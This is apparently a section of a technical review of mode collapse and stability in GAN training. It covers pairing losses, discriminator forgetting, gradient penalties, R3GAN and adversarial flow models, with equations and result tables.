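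An appendix to the 2022 paper proposes adding a wide kernel to a narrow one, so that the wide one reaches distant samples and the narrow one places them accurately. In a test with one real and one generated point 10 units apart, the generated point failed to converge with a kernel of width 0.1 and converged slowly with kernels of width 1 and 10. With the sum of all three, it moved quickly both far from the real point and close to it.

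### Valleys in the loss

Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, ask what the generator's loss looks like as a function of the sample positions, if the discriminator can be any continuous function and reaches its optimum. They compare the original loss with the relativistic pairing loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau had proposed earlier. The original loss judges each real point $x_i$ and each generated sample $y_i$ separately. The pairing loss judges only the difference between their scores:

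$$\min_{y_1,\dots,y_n}\;\max_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h\big(f(x_i)-f(y_i)\big), \qquad h(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$$

The discriminator is trained to score each real point above the generated sample paired with it, and the generator is trained to prevent this. With two real points and two generated samples, each loss has only a few possible values, and the generator is trained to reach the lowest.

| Position of the two samples | Original loss | Pairing loss |
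|---|---|---|
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |
| One on a real point, the other elsewhere | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| One on each real point | −0.69 | −0.69 |

With the original loss, the collapsed state, in which two generated samples sit on the same real point, is a local minimum. The discriminator cannot reliably tell the samples from the real point, and its best output there is a probability of one third that the input is real. As soon as one sample moves away, the discriminator recognizes it as generated, and the loss rises from −0.48 to −0.35. The loss falls to −0.69 only when that sample reaches the other real point.

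With the pairing loss, one sample is paired with the real point it sits on, so the two get equal scores whatever the discriminator does. The other sample is paired with the empty real point, and the discriminator can already separate those two perfectly. As this second sample moves to the empty point, the loss stays at −0.35 until it arrives, then drops.

Sun and colleagues prove the general result for $n$ distinct real points. The original loss has $n^n-n!$ bad local minima, one for every way of placing all samples on real points so that at least two share a point. For ten points, that is almost ten billion. The same holds for the hinge and least-squares losses. With the pairing loss, every starting position has a path to the best solution along which the loss never rises.

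Huang and colleagues use this result to justify the pairing loss in their 2025 GAN. They argue that the original loss produces a single decision boundary, so the generator can succeed by moving all its samples just past it, wherever they land.

### What the landscape theorem leaves out

Sun and colleagues point out that training does not necessarily follow a path just because the loss never rises along it. In the two-point example, the pairing loss is flat along the whole path, so there is no slope to descend. The direction in which samples move must still come from how the discriminator network interpolates between its training points.

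The theorem also assumes that each real point stays paired with the same sample. Image training draws fresh noise at every step, so a real image is paired with a different sample each time. In the two-point example, averaging the loss over all four possible pairs gives −0.35 when both samples are on one real point and −0.17 when one of them has left. Leaving raises the loss, so the collapsed state is a local minimum, as it was with the original loss.

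When the densities overlap, random pairing does not change the ideal gradient. The optimal discriminator output is $\log(p/q)$ plus a constant, as substitution into the condition for a maximum confirms. The input gradient is therefore the same score difference as before, and the missing mode in the two-Gaussian example still pulls samples only weakly. For any given discriminator, the pairing loss changes only the strength of the push on a sample, which is $1/(1+e^{f(y)-f(x)})$ in its non-saturating form, and it can change the direction only by training a different discriminator.

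In the isolated points model, which has a smoother discriminator, samples get stuck near one real point even though, for equal masses, the linear loss is a pairing loss with $h(t)=t$. The theorem of Sun and colleagues does not cover this loss because the loss has no upper bound, as they note for the Wasserstein GAN. But a strong penalty on a kernel discriminator keeps all scores small, which makes the logistic loss almost linear. The same resting places should therefore appear with the logistic pairing loss. Pairing removes the valleys when the discriminator can separate any two points, however close, which real discriminators cannot do.

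### Does pairing help in practice?

Sun and colleagues trained small networks on 100 points in two clusters, around 0 and 4. With the original loss, the discriminator's loss stayed near 0.48, the value in the table for two samples on one point. At iteration 2,800, the discriminator gave a probability of about one third at 0, where the samples were, and about 1 at 4. This is good evidence that training had reached the collapsed state the theory describes. With the pairing loss, training escaped from a similar state after about 800 iterations, roughly three times faster. With even narrower networks, the samples covered both clusters in all five runs with the pairing loss, but failed to in two runs with the original loss.

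The difference was larger when the clusters were unequal. When two thirds of the data were in one cluster, samples from the generator trained with the original loss collapsed onto that cluster, while samples from the one trained with the pairing loss matched the data's proportions. On a set of handwritten 5s and 7s with far more 7s, training with the original loss produced only 7s, while training with the pairing loss produced 13 5s in 64 samples.

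On CIFAR-10 the benefit depended on the network.

| Network | FID, original loss | FID, pairing loss |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 49.13 | 33.79 |
| Convolutional, spectral normalization | 28.07 | 27.16 |
| ResNet, spectral normalization | 20.13 | 19.31 |
| ResNet, spectral normalization, a quarter of the channels | 45.20 | 31.26 |

Pairing helped most when the networks were narrow or had no spectral normalization. For well-regularized networks of normal size, it gained about one point. On STL-10 photographs, the plain convolutional network did slightly worse with pairing (52.54) than without it (50.38). Sun and colleagues suspect that spectral normalization smooths the landscape and so removes most of the difference. The random-pair calculation is a reason to be cautious about crediting these gains to the theorem, because the theorem does not describe how image batches are paired.

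### When the discriminator forgets

Some collapsed generators never converge. In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2018), a small GAN with the non-saturating loss is trained on eight Gaussians arranged in a circle. Its samples move around the circle indefinitely in a single cluster. The discriminator's gradients with respect to its input point away from the current generated samples, whether or not there are real data in that direction. At iteration 3,500, the discriminator even classifies the generator's samples from iteration 3,000 as real.

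Thanh-Tung and Tran trace this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while it learns a new one. The discriminator's task changes whenever the generator moves, and its training batches include no past samples, so nothing keeps its scores low where those samples were. They also found forgetting on handwritten digits, where they plotted the score along a random line through each real image. At iteration 100,000 the score fell along the line for every image they plotted, and at iteration 200,000 it rose.

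The Dirac-GAN shows why training on even one old sample helps. Suppose the real point is at 0, the current sample is to its right, and the discriminator has one hidden layer and bounded weights. Thanh-Tung and Tran prove that the best discriminator then slopes in one direction everywhere, so it gives high scores to the left of the real point, where the sample may have been a moment ago. If the batch also contains an old sample from the left, the discriminator must peak at 0, and the current sample moves toward 0 and nearly settles there. Storing old samples does not scale well to images because covering a high-dimensional distribution takes too many of them.

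Suggested remedies that need less computation include optimizers with momentum, which carry over gradients from earlier steps. Penalties such as R1 also help, by making each real point a local peak of the discriminator's score. A peak there is correct wherever the generated samples are, so training doesn't push the discriminator to unlearn it. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) adapts methods from continual learning and reports better GANs with little extra computation. *Overcoming Mode Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training* (2021) trains several discriminators, so that one can retain modes that another has lost.

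### A generator that looks ahead

In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) argue that the generator's update makes samples move from mode to mode. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by putting every sample at the point with the highest score. The discriminator then lowers the score there, the samples move to whichever point now scores highest, and the cycle repeats.

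Their remedy lets the generator take the discriminator's reaction into account. Write $V(\theta,\psi)$ for the GAN objective, with generator parameters $\theta$ and discriminator parameters $\psi$. Before each generator step, the method simulates $K$ discriminator steps, which lead to parameters $\psi_K$. The generator then descends

$$\frac{dV}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial V(\theta,\psi_K)}{\partial\theta} + \Big(\frac{d\psi_K}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial V(\theta,\psi_K)}{\partial\psi_K}$$

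Ordinary training uses only the first term, even if the discriminator takes $K$ real steps between generator steps. The second term measures how the discriminator would respond to a change in the generator, and it reduces the generator's tendency to bunch its samples together.

In the Dirac-GAN, this term acts as damping. Near the solution, $K$ simulated steps of size $\eta$ have the same effect on the eigenvalues as an R1 penalty of weight $K\eta/2$. With $K=10$ and $\eta=0.1$, the eigenvalues are $-0.25\pm0.43i$, so the sample spirals in to the data. Ten real discriminator steps instead would only make the sample circle faster. To first order in $\eta$, a single simulated step adds the same term to the generator's loss as Nagarajan and Kolter's remedy.

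On a mixture of eight Gaussians, an ordinary GAN's samples moved from mode to mode, while simulating ten discriminator steps was enough to spread them over all eight. Metz and colleagues also used images of three handwritten digits and counted how many of the 1,000 possible combinations the generator produced.

| Size of discriminator relative to generator | $K=0$ | $K=1$ | $K=5$ | $K=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
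| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Simulating steps ahead helped at both discriminator sizes, but doubling the discriminator's size helped more, raising the number of combinations covered from 31 to 628 without any simulated steps. Much of the missing coverage in this test seems to come from a discriminator too small to detect which combinations are absent.

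### One step, two losses

Zadorozhnyy, Cheng and Ye, in *Adaptive Weighted Discriminator for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, look inside a single discriminator step. The discriminator's objective is a sum of a real part $L_r$, which rewards high scores on real data, and a fake part $L_f$, which rewards low scores on generated samples. A small step along the combined gradient changes the real part in proportion to

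$$\|\nabla L_r\|^2 + \|\nabla L_r\|\,\|\nabla L_f\|\cos\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the fake gradient is twice as long as the real one and the angle is 150 degrees, this comes to $-0.73$ in units of $\|\nabla L_r\|^2$. The step improves the scores of generated samples and worsens those of real data.

Zadorozhnyy and colleagues expect the generator to leave a mode that it has just begun to learn. When generated samples first reach a mode, the discriminator lowers their scores, which also lowers the scores of the real data nearby. The generator then moves its samples to regions with higher scores.

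In measurements over 50 steps in the first epoch of training a DCGAN on CIFAR-10, the two gradients were always more than 90 degrees apart, often close to 180, and many steps worsened the real part. This shows that the gradients conflict but doesn't establish the supposed cause, because images from the first epoch are still far from the real data. A change that raises all scores equally also helps the real part and hurts the fake part, wherever the samples are. If the generator matches the data perfectly, the two gradients are opposite and cancel, so a large angle can also be a sign of success.

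One remedy reweights the real and fake parts of the discriminator's loss at every step so that neither gets worse, to first order, and usually gives more weight to the real part. On eight Gaussians, an ordinary GAN reached two or three clusters and then left them, while the scores of real data stayed near 0 and differed between clusters. With the new weights, the samples gradually reached all eight. FID on CIFAR-10 fell from 21.7 to 12.32 for a GAN with spectral normalization, but only from 12.42 to 11.82 for AutoGAN, whose architecture was found by automated search.

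Thanh-Tung and Tran also gave the real part more weight, but did so to keep the discriminator from forgetting distant real data. With ten times the weight, a DCGAN's Inception score on CIFAR-10 across ten runs rose from 2.05 to 3.38, and its spread fell from 0.91 to 0.08. The baseline is very weak, so the result mainly shows that the weighting prevents failed runs.

Fixed weights $w_r$ and $w_f$ on the real and generated terms of the discriminator's loss do not change the direction in which an optimal discriminator's gradient moves generated samples. The optimal score becomes $\log(p/q)+\log(w_r/w_f)$, and the added constant has no gradient. When $w_r > w_f$, the constant also raises scores on real data, so the high scores that Zadorozhnyy and colleagues take as a sign of stability come partly from the weighting. If $w_r$ is ten times $w_f$, an optimal discriminator gives real data a probability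 of 0.91 even when the generator is perfect.

### Telling the explanations apart

Whether the samples stay put is the most useful clue, because the explanations differ on it.

| Explanation | What collapsed samples do | What should free them |
|---|---|---|
| Short reach of the discriminator | Rest in a cluster about as wide as the kernel | A wider kernel, or several widths |
| Valleys in the loss | Rest on a mode while the discriminator's loss stays constant | The pairing loss |
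| Forgetting | Move from mode to mode | Old samples, momentum, looking ahead |
| Unequal progress | Leave a mode soon after reaching it | More weight on real data |

In the two-cluster runs of Sun and colleagues, the generated samples stayed near one cluster while the loss held steady, so forgetting cannot be the main cause there. The samples kept moving in Thanh-Tung and Tran's eight-Gaussian runs, so they were not stuck in a valley of the loss.

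Varying the discriminator's memory distinguishes two possible causes of samples gathering on a few modes, forgetting and short reach. In the isolated points model, the discriminator is a sum over all past positions of the samples, and the penalty $\lambda$ sets how quickly old positions fade. In the 2022 simulations, old positions took about 100,000 steps to fade, longer than the whole run. The resting places near a real point are the same for every $\lambda$, so a better memory cannot remove them. It can even do harm, because a runaway sample is driven by the discriminator's memory of its past positions.

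Thanh-Tung and Tran also saw collapse without forgetting when they trained on handwritten digits with a weak version of the penalty on the lines between real and generated samples. The real images were at peaks of the score throughout training, but the peaks were narrow, the score was flat between them, and the generated samples lacked variety. Becker and colleagues' model predicts a similar result for a narrow kernel.

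Another test is to average the generator's parameters, which reduces cycling but should not move samples out of a valley. Sun and colleagues found that averaging improved results with both the original loss and the pairing loss, but the gap between them stayed about the same. Cycling and valleys therefore seem to be separate problems that can occur in the same run.

The success of a remedy is weaker evidence about the cause. On eight Gaussians, momentum, R1, looking ahead and reweighting all stopped the samples from travelling, although they were proposed with different explanations. R1 and looking ahead both damp the cycle of the Dirac-GAN, so they may work for the same reason. Reweighting, which puts extra weight on real data, does not damp it, because the real point there always scores 0 and its loss has no gradient. Reweighting must therefore act through something that the Dirac-GAN lacks,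 such as the scores of other modes.

Forgetting and unequal progress can occur together. A discriminator step that lowers the scores of real data near the samples drives the samples away, and forgetting lets them return later to a mode they have left. In the same run, short reach and valleys can hold samples in place whenever the discriminator's slope is too small to carry them across a gap. None of these experiments tracks all four effects at once, so their relative importance for large image GANs is unknown. The models of collapse by Becker and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues also let samples move freely, whereas a continuous generator cannot cover separate clusters without placing some samples between them.

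## Which training methods hold up in practice?

For years, careful tuning seemed to matter more than the choice of loss. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues gave several GAN losses the same large budget for hyperparameter search and random restarts, and most reached similar FIDs. None of the losses consistently beat the non-saturating GAN of 2014. Kurach and colleagues (2019) then compared penalties, normalization layers and architectures, and recommended the non-saturating loss with spectral normalization as a starting point. This fits the density-ratio theory, in which most losses push a sample in the same direction and differ only in how strongly they push.

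Training became unstable again with larger networks. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2019) trained BigGAN on ImageNet with much larger batches and networks than earlier GANs. Its images were the best of their time, but training collapsed late in the run, so they kept a checkpoint from before the collapse. By then the discriminator classified over 98% of its training images correctly and did little better than chance on held-out ones. A strong R1 penalty prevented the collapse but lowered the Inception score by 45%.

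### A pairing loss with two penalties

R3GAN, the 2025 model of Huang and colleagues, was an attempt to get stability without that cost. Its discriminator maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p,\,z}\big[\phi\big(f(x)-f(G(z))\big)\big] - \frac g2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 - \frac g2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$$

with $\phi(u)=-\log(1+e^{-u})$. Huang and colleagues chose the first term, the relativistic pairing loss, to prevent mode collapse, and the other two, R1 and R2, to make training converge.

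They prove two propositions about this combination. The first is that training with the pairing loss alone does not always converge. In the Dirac-GAN, the real point always scores 0, so the pairing loss is $\phi(-st)$, which differs from the original loss only by a constant. The position and the slope therefore follow the same circle as before.

The second proposition is that adding R1 or R2 gives local convergence under almost the same assumptions that Mescheder and colleagues made. The one weaker assumption is that the discriminator may return any constant on the data at the solution, because the loss depends only on differences between scores.

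Near the solution, the pairing loss damps the discriminator no more than the original loss does. In the damping matrix $Q$, it replaces the average of $\nabla_\psi f\,\nabla_\psi f^\top$ over real data with the covariance of $\nabla_\psi f$, which subtracts the outer product of the mean gradient from that average. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example with $f(x)=wx^2$, this changes the eigenvalues from $-0.05\pm0.33i$ to $-0.022\pm0.33i$, so 66% of the distance to the solution remains after each cycle instead of 39%. If the pairing loss is better in practice, the advantage must therefore come from its behavior far from the solution.

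### One thousand combinations of digits

Huang and colleagues tested this on StackedMNIST, a dataset of three-digit images with 1,000 equally common modes that Metz and colleagues also used. They used small residual networks without normalization layers and counted the modes with a pretrained digit classifier. The last column below is the KL divergence between the generated distribution over modes and a uniform one.

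| Loss | Penalties | Modes covered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Original | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Pairing | R1 | Diverged | – |
| Original | R1 | Diverged | – |

With R1 alone, training diverged early under both losses, and varying the penalty weight from 0.1 to 100 did not prevent this. Each time, the discriminator's gradient at the generated samples exploded.

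The local theorem could not have predicted this because it only describes training near the solution, where the real and generated samples coincide. R1 and R2 then act in the same places, and either is enough. At the start of training the samples are far apart, so R1 flattens the discriminator's score around real images but does not limit its slope around generated ones, which is the slope the generator uses.

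The theorem also does not explain the gap between 1,000 and 693 modes, since both losses have the same guarantee once they have a penalty. A generator that spread its samples evenly over 693 modes would have a KL divergence of 0.37. The measured value was 0.927, so the generator trained with the original loss also spread its samples very unevenly over the modes it covered.

Huang and colleagues explain the better coverage with the landscape theorem of Sun and colleagues, but that theorem does not cover the random pairing in Huang's training batches. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pairing helps coverage, but not that the theorem explains why. It also uses only one small architecture and one dataset, with no spread reported across runs. Because every run uses penalties, the experiment does not test the first proposition.

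Counting modes also doesn't detect collapse within a mode. In *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026), a GAN with R1 covered every cluster of a two-dimensional mixture, but its samples bunched together within each cluster. Adding another regularizer spread them out. A generator that drew each digit in only one way could still cover all 1,000 modes of StackedMNIST.

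### How much of the image quality comes from the loss

Huang and colleagues then rebuilt StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, in stages. They trained each version until its discriminator had processed five million real photographs of faces at 256 by 256 pixels. The generator and discriminator each had roughly 19 to 25 million parameters.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Stripped of its special features | 12.46 |
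| With the pairing loss, R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| With a residual architecture | 9.95 |
| With wider, grouped convolutions (R3GAN) | 7.05 |

The new loss accounts for 0.81 of the 5.41 points between the stripped version and R3GAN, and the architecture accounts for the rest. The stripped version already had R1 and trained stably on faces, but training with R1 alone diverged on StackedMNIST, so whether a GAN needs the second penalty evidently depends on the data and the networks.

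Huang and colleagues argue that the new loss contributed more than the 0.81 points in the table, because its stability let them modernize the networks. That is plausible, but they did not train the final architecture with the old loss, so the table cannot confirm it.

After full training with tuned settings, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on the faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 at a similar size. Its recall was also higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.43. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.09 in one pass, slightly better than the 2.23 that EDM, a strong diffusion model, reaches in 79 passes. Its recall there was 0.59, a little below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models.

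The recipe still needs tuning. The final penalty weight was 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and 15 on the large faces, a factor of 3,000, and each run began with a weight ten times its final value. Huang and colleagues wanted a strong penalty early because it smooths two distributions that are still far apart. They also tried the common shortcut of applying the penalties to only one batch in eight. FID got slightly worse on photographs, and training failed to converge on StackedMNIST and several two-dimensional datasets.

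### Tying each sample to its noise

R3GAN's loss and penalties did not transfer to a standard transformer in *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Training diverged on ImageNet at all three penalty weights they tried (0.1, 0.25 and 0.5). Their setup was not identical to R3GAN's, because they approximated the penalties by comparing scores before and after adding slight noise to the image, on a quarter of each batch.

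Lin and colleagues blame the freedom of the GAN objective. It asks only that the generated distribution match the data, and infinitely many maps from noise to images do that, so the generator can drift among them during training. Their remedy gives the noise $z$ as many dimensions as the image and adds a transport loss to the generator's objective:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\tfrac1n\|G(z)-z\|^2\Big]$$

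where $n$ is the number of dimensions. Among all maps that match the data, exactly one has the lowest transport cost if the noise is Gaussian. On a one-dimensional mixture, their model learned the same map from every random initialization, while ordinary GANs learned different ones.

A small model was trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels for 20 epochs with the middle penalty weight. FID was 175 without the transport loss, 54 with $\lambda=0.2$, and 157 with $\lambda=0.5$, where the two runs gave very different results.

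The transport loss pulls each sample toward its own noise, regardless of where the data are. In the Dirac-GAN, such a pull also damps the training dynamics, which suggests a second explanation for the loss's success. If the noise is at the data point and the pull is 0.2 times the distance, the eigenvalues change from $\pm0.5i$ to $-0.1\pm0.49i$, and the sample spirals in without any penalty on the discriminator. Preventing drift among maps cannot explain this convergence, because the Dirac-GAN has only one possible map. The ImageNet experiment does not show whether the loss helps by damping or by preventing drift.

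The pull can also keep samples from reaching the data. If the noise is at 1 instead, and the discriminator has an R1 penalty of weight 0.3, the sample comes to rest at about 0.2 and never reaches the data at 0. Reducing the pull from 0.2 to 0.01 moves the resting point to about 0.01. Lin and colleagues found that reducing the pull also helped in practice. FID after 100 epochs was 29.4 with a constant $\lambda=0.2$ and 8.51 with $\lambda$ falling gradually to 0.01.

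The largest model of standard depth, with 28 layers, reached an FID of 2.38 in one pass. Versions that passed the image through the same layers two and four times reached 2.08 and 1.94. Each was trained as a single generator, with no supervision between passes. All three results used augmentation of the discriminator's inputs and guidance from a separately trained classifier, which pushes each sample toward its class. Without guidance or augmentation, the 28-layer model scored 3.98, so the discriminator's gradient accounts for only part of the 2.38 result. That is still far better than the 8.30 that an ordinary flow model with the same architecture reached in 250 steps.

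Lin and colleagues report in an appendix that training did not improve with separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator, as Heusel and colleagues had proposed, or with an optimizer designed to reduce oscillation. A running average of the generator's parameters always performed much better than the current parameters, and late in training Lin and colleagues repeatedly copied the average back into the generator. When progress stalled, they reloaded an older discriminator. The gain from averaging suggests that the generator was still oscillating.

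### Short steps along a path

The same framework can split the journey from noise to image into steps. A flow model defines a path between a real image $x$ and a noise image $z$ by

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,z$$

so that $t=1$ is pure noise and $t=0$ is the image. The generator moves samples from one time to a slightly earlier one, and the discriminator compares the result with real images that carry the right amount of noise for that time.

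Short steps keep the two distributions close. Suppose the only real data point is at 4, the noise is a standard Gaussian, and an untrained generator leaves its input unchanged. In a single jump from $t=1$ to $t=0$, the discriminator compares a Gaussian around 0 with a single point at 4, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum of 0.69. In a step from $t=0.5$ to $t=0.49$, it compares a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 with one whose mean is 2.04 and standard deviation 0.49, and the divergence is about 0.0009.

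When the steps are very short, the real and generated distributions overlap almost completely, but a difference this small is hard to detect in a batch of a few hundred images. This may be why Lin and colleagues report in *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* that training becomes less stable as the steps shrink, although they expect short steps to ease the vanishing gradient. The method breaks down at a step of zero because there is nothing left to compare.

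Their solution is to compare velocities instead of positions. The generator outputs a velocity $u$ at each point of the path, as in an ordinary flow model, and the discriminator gives a velocity $v$ the score

$$\nabla_x f(x_t,t)\cdot v + \partial_t f(x_t,t)$$

which is the rate at which $f$ changes along $v$. A least-squares loss trains the discriminator to give $+1$ to the velocity $z-x$ of a real path and $-1$ to the generator's velocity. Because the score is linear in the velocity, its gradient with respect to $u$ is simply $\nabla_x f$. Lin and colleagues argue that this gradient cannot vanish under an optimal discriminator while the generator's velocity is wrong.

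A short calculation shows which way it points, and suggests why they could drop R1 and R2. Many real paths pass through the same point $x_t$, so the real velocity there is random, with some mean $v$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Write $\delta = v-u$ for the generator's error and $J=\nabla_x f$. If $J$ and $\partial_t f$ can take any values at each point, the discriminator's loss with the best $\partial_t f$ is

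$$\tfrac12\,(J\cdot\delta-2)^2 + J^\top\Sigma J, \qquad\text{so}\qquad J = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\delta}{1+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

when $\Sigma$ is invertible. The product $J\cdot\delta$ is positive whenever there is an error, so a small step along $J$ always brings the generator's velocity closer to the correct one.

The second term in the loss acts as a gradient penalty, since it is a squared input gradient weighted by the variance of the real velocities. Instance noise adds a similar penalty to an ordinary GAN. In one dimension with variance 1, an error of 0.1 gives a slope of about 0.1, and the slope shrinks with the error. With variance 0, the same error gives a slope of 20, and the slope grows as the error shrinks. The penalty is therefore weak wherever a noisy image nearly determines its source, because the velocity then has little variance. This happens close to the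 data when the training set is finite.

Lin and colleagues used the method mainly to improve flow models that others had already trained. Without guidance, ten more epochs with the adversarial objective lowered the FID of SiT, which works on compressed images, from 8.26 to 3.63, and that of JiT, which works on pixels, from 7.17 to 3.57. Ten more epochs of ordinary flow training gave 8.64 and 9.30, so the improvement came from the adversarial objective. With guidance, FID fell less: SiT improved from 2.06 to 1.53, and JiT only from 1.86 to 1.80. These models still take many steps to generate each image.

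Dropping the penalties did not make training robust. The reported runs used 16 discriminator updates per generator update. With 8, SiT diverged to an FID of 295, and with 32 it reached 3.68. Raising the learning rate fivefold also made it diverge. A better-trained discriminator helps here, whereas in the DCGAN experiment of Arjovsky and Bottou it destroyed the generator's gradient signal. The choice of loss mattered less, with FIDs of 3.54 for the non-saturating loss, 3.63 for least squares and 4.00 for the hinge loss.

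### Larger GANs and their failures

A transformer GAN can also work without the transport loss. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, trained for 60 epochs and reached an FID of 1.56 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, generating each image in one pass. Their generator produces images at several resolutions before the final one, and the discriminator scores each resolution separately.

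They found that separate judgements can conflict. The gradient at each resolution may well point toward the data, but not necessarily toward the same realistic image, so an early stage may move toward one mode and a later stage toward another. In a smaller test model, the distance between an intermediate image and the final one was often more than 80% of the final image's magnitude, and it tended to grow during training. A loss that ties the intermediate images to the final one reduced the conflict.

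Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, turn large trained text-to-image diffusion models into one-step generators using the original logistic adversarial loss, with no pairing. The one-step versions of SDXL and SD3.5-M had FIDs of 11.03 and 13.73 on 10,000 captions, better than the multi-step originals. The pairing loss is therefore not essential, at least for a generator that starts with broad coverage.

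One discriminator design passes images through a frozen image encoder, mixes the resulting features at random, and feeds them to a small trainable network. Training collapsed when this network was an ordinary transformer. With limits on how strongly each layer could amplify its input, a transformer trained well and reached an FID of 14.54 in an early test, compared with 19.02 for a convolutional network.

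This discriminator returns many scores per image, which weakens the usual form of R1. If half the scores have slope $+10$ in some direction and half have slope $-10$, their average has slope 0, so a penalty on the average's slope is zero in that direction. Li and colleagues instead penalize the slope of every score.

The random mixing caused a slower failure. With one mixing fixed for the whole run, FID improved quickly, then oscillated and got worse, and data augmentation did not fix this. The discriminator separated real from generated images by a margin of about 5 under the mixing it had trained with, but about 0 under a new one. Li and colleagues explain that a fixed mixing is nearly insensitive to some directions in feature space, so the generator gets little gradient to correct errors in those directions. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps kept FID improving. If their explanation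 is right, a discriminator can give a useful gradient for thousands of steps and still leave the same errors uncorrected.

Simple GANs still fail in long-known ways. *Estimating Causal Bounds From Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) used a GAN as a baseline and widened its networks from 16 to 1,024 units. The error in the GAN's lower bound was about 0.01 at widths up to 64 and 0.86 at 1,024. The paper attributes the increase to a discriminator too strong to give useful feedback, but its evidence is the final error, not a measurement of the gradient. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still calls mode collapse the central concern with adversarial training.

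### What a low FID is evidence for

The best one-step generators on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels now include several without a trained discriminator.

| Method | Trained discriminator | FID |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | Yes | 6.95 |
| StyleGAN-XL | Yes | 2.30 |
| Adversarial flow model, 112 layers | Yes | 1.94 |
| Hyun and colleagues | Yes | 1.56 |
| Drifting Models | No | 1.54 |
| Priming Models | No | 1.19 |

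*Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) introduced Priming Models, which first learn to remove a fixed amount of noise from real images and then learn to match the real distribution. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) describes the second-stage loss as the transport cost between generated and real images in the feature spaces of frozen networks, minus the transport cost between two batches of generated images. This loss moves samples toward real images and away from each other, as a density-ratio gradient does. The success of Priming Models is consistent with the theory of attraction and repulsion, but it suggests that this direction doesn't have to come from an adversary.

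As with Drifting Models, pretrained features can make a method's FID overstate its sample quality. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which discriminators with ImageNet features improved FID but not results in perceptual studies. The ranking in the table is therefore less certain than the precise scores suggest.

The results support the theory that the discriminator's slope needs a limit. On StackedMNIST, training diverged with R1 alone, which limits the slope only on real data, and *ROAD* needed limits inside the network as well. The local convergence theorem is a less reliable practical guide. It covers both R1 alone and the two penalties together, but training also diverged with both penalties in a standard transformer. These runs do not contradict the theorem, because they began far from any solution and it guarantees convergence only from nearby.

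Few experiments at this scale have tested whether the discriminator's gradient points the right way. FID measures how close the generated distribution is to the real one, but it can't show how the distribution got there. In the digit GANs of Milne and colleagues, FID improved even as the samples followed their own gradients less and less closely. Measuring how closely samples follow their gradients in R3GAN or an adversarial flow model would show whether modern generators do any better. Testing the gradient itself would require training a discriminator with R1 and R2 on a benchmark like that of Korotin and colleagues, where the true direction is known.
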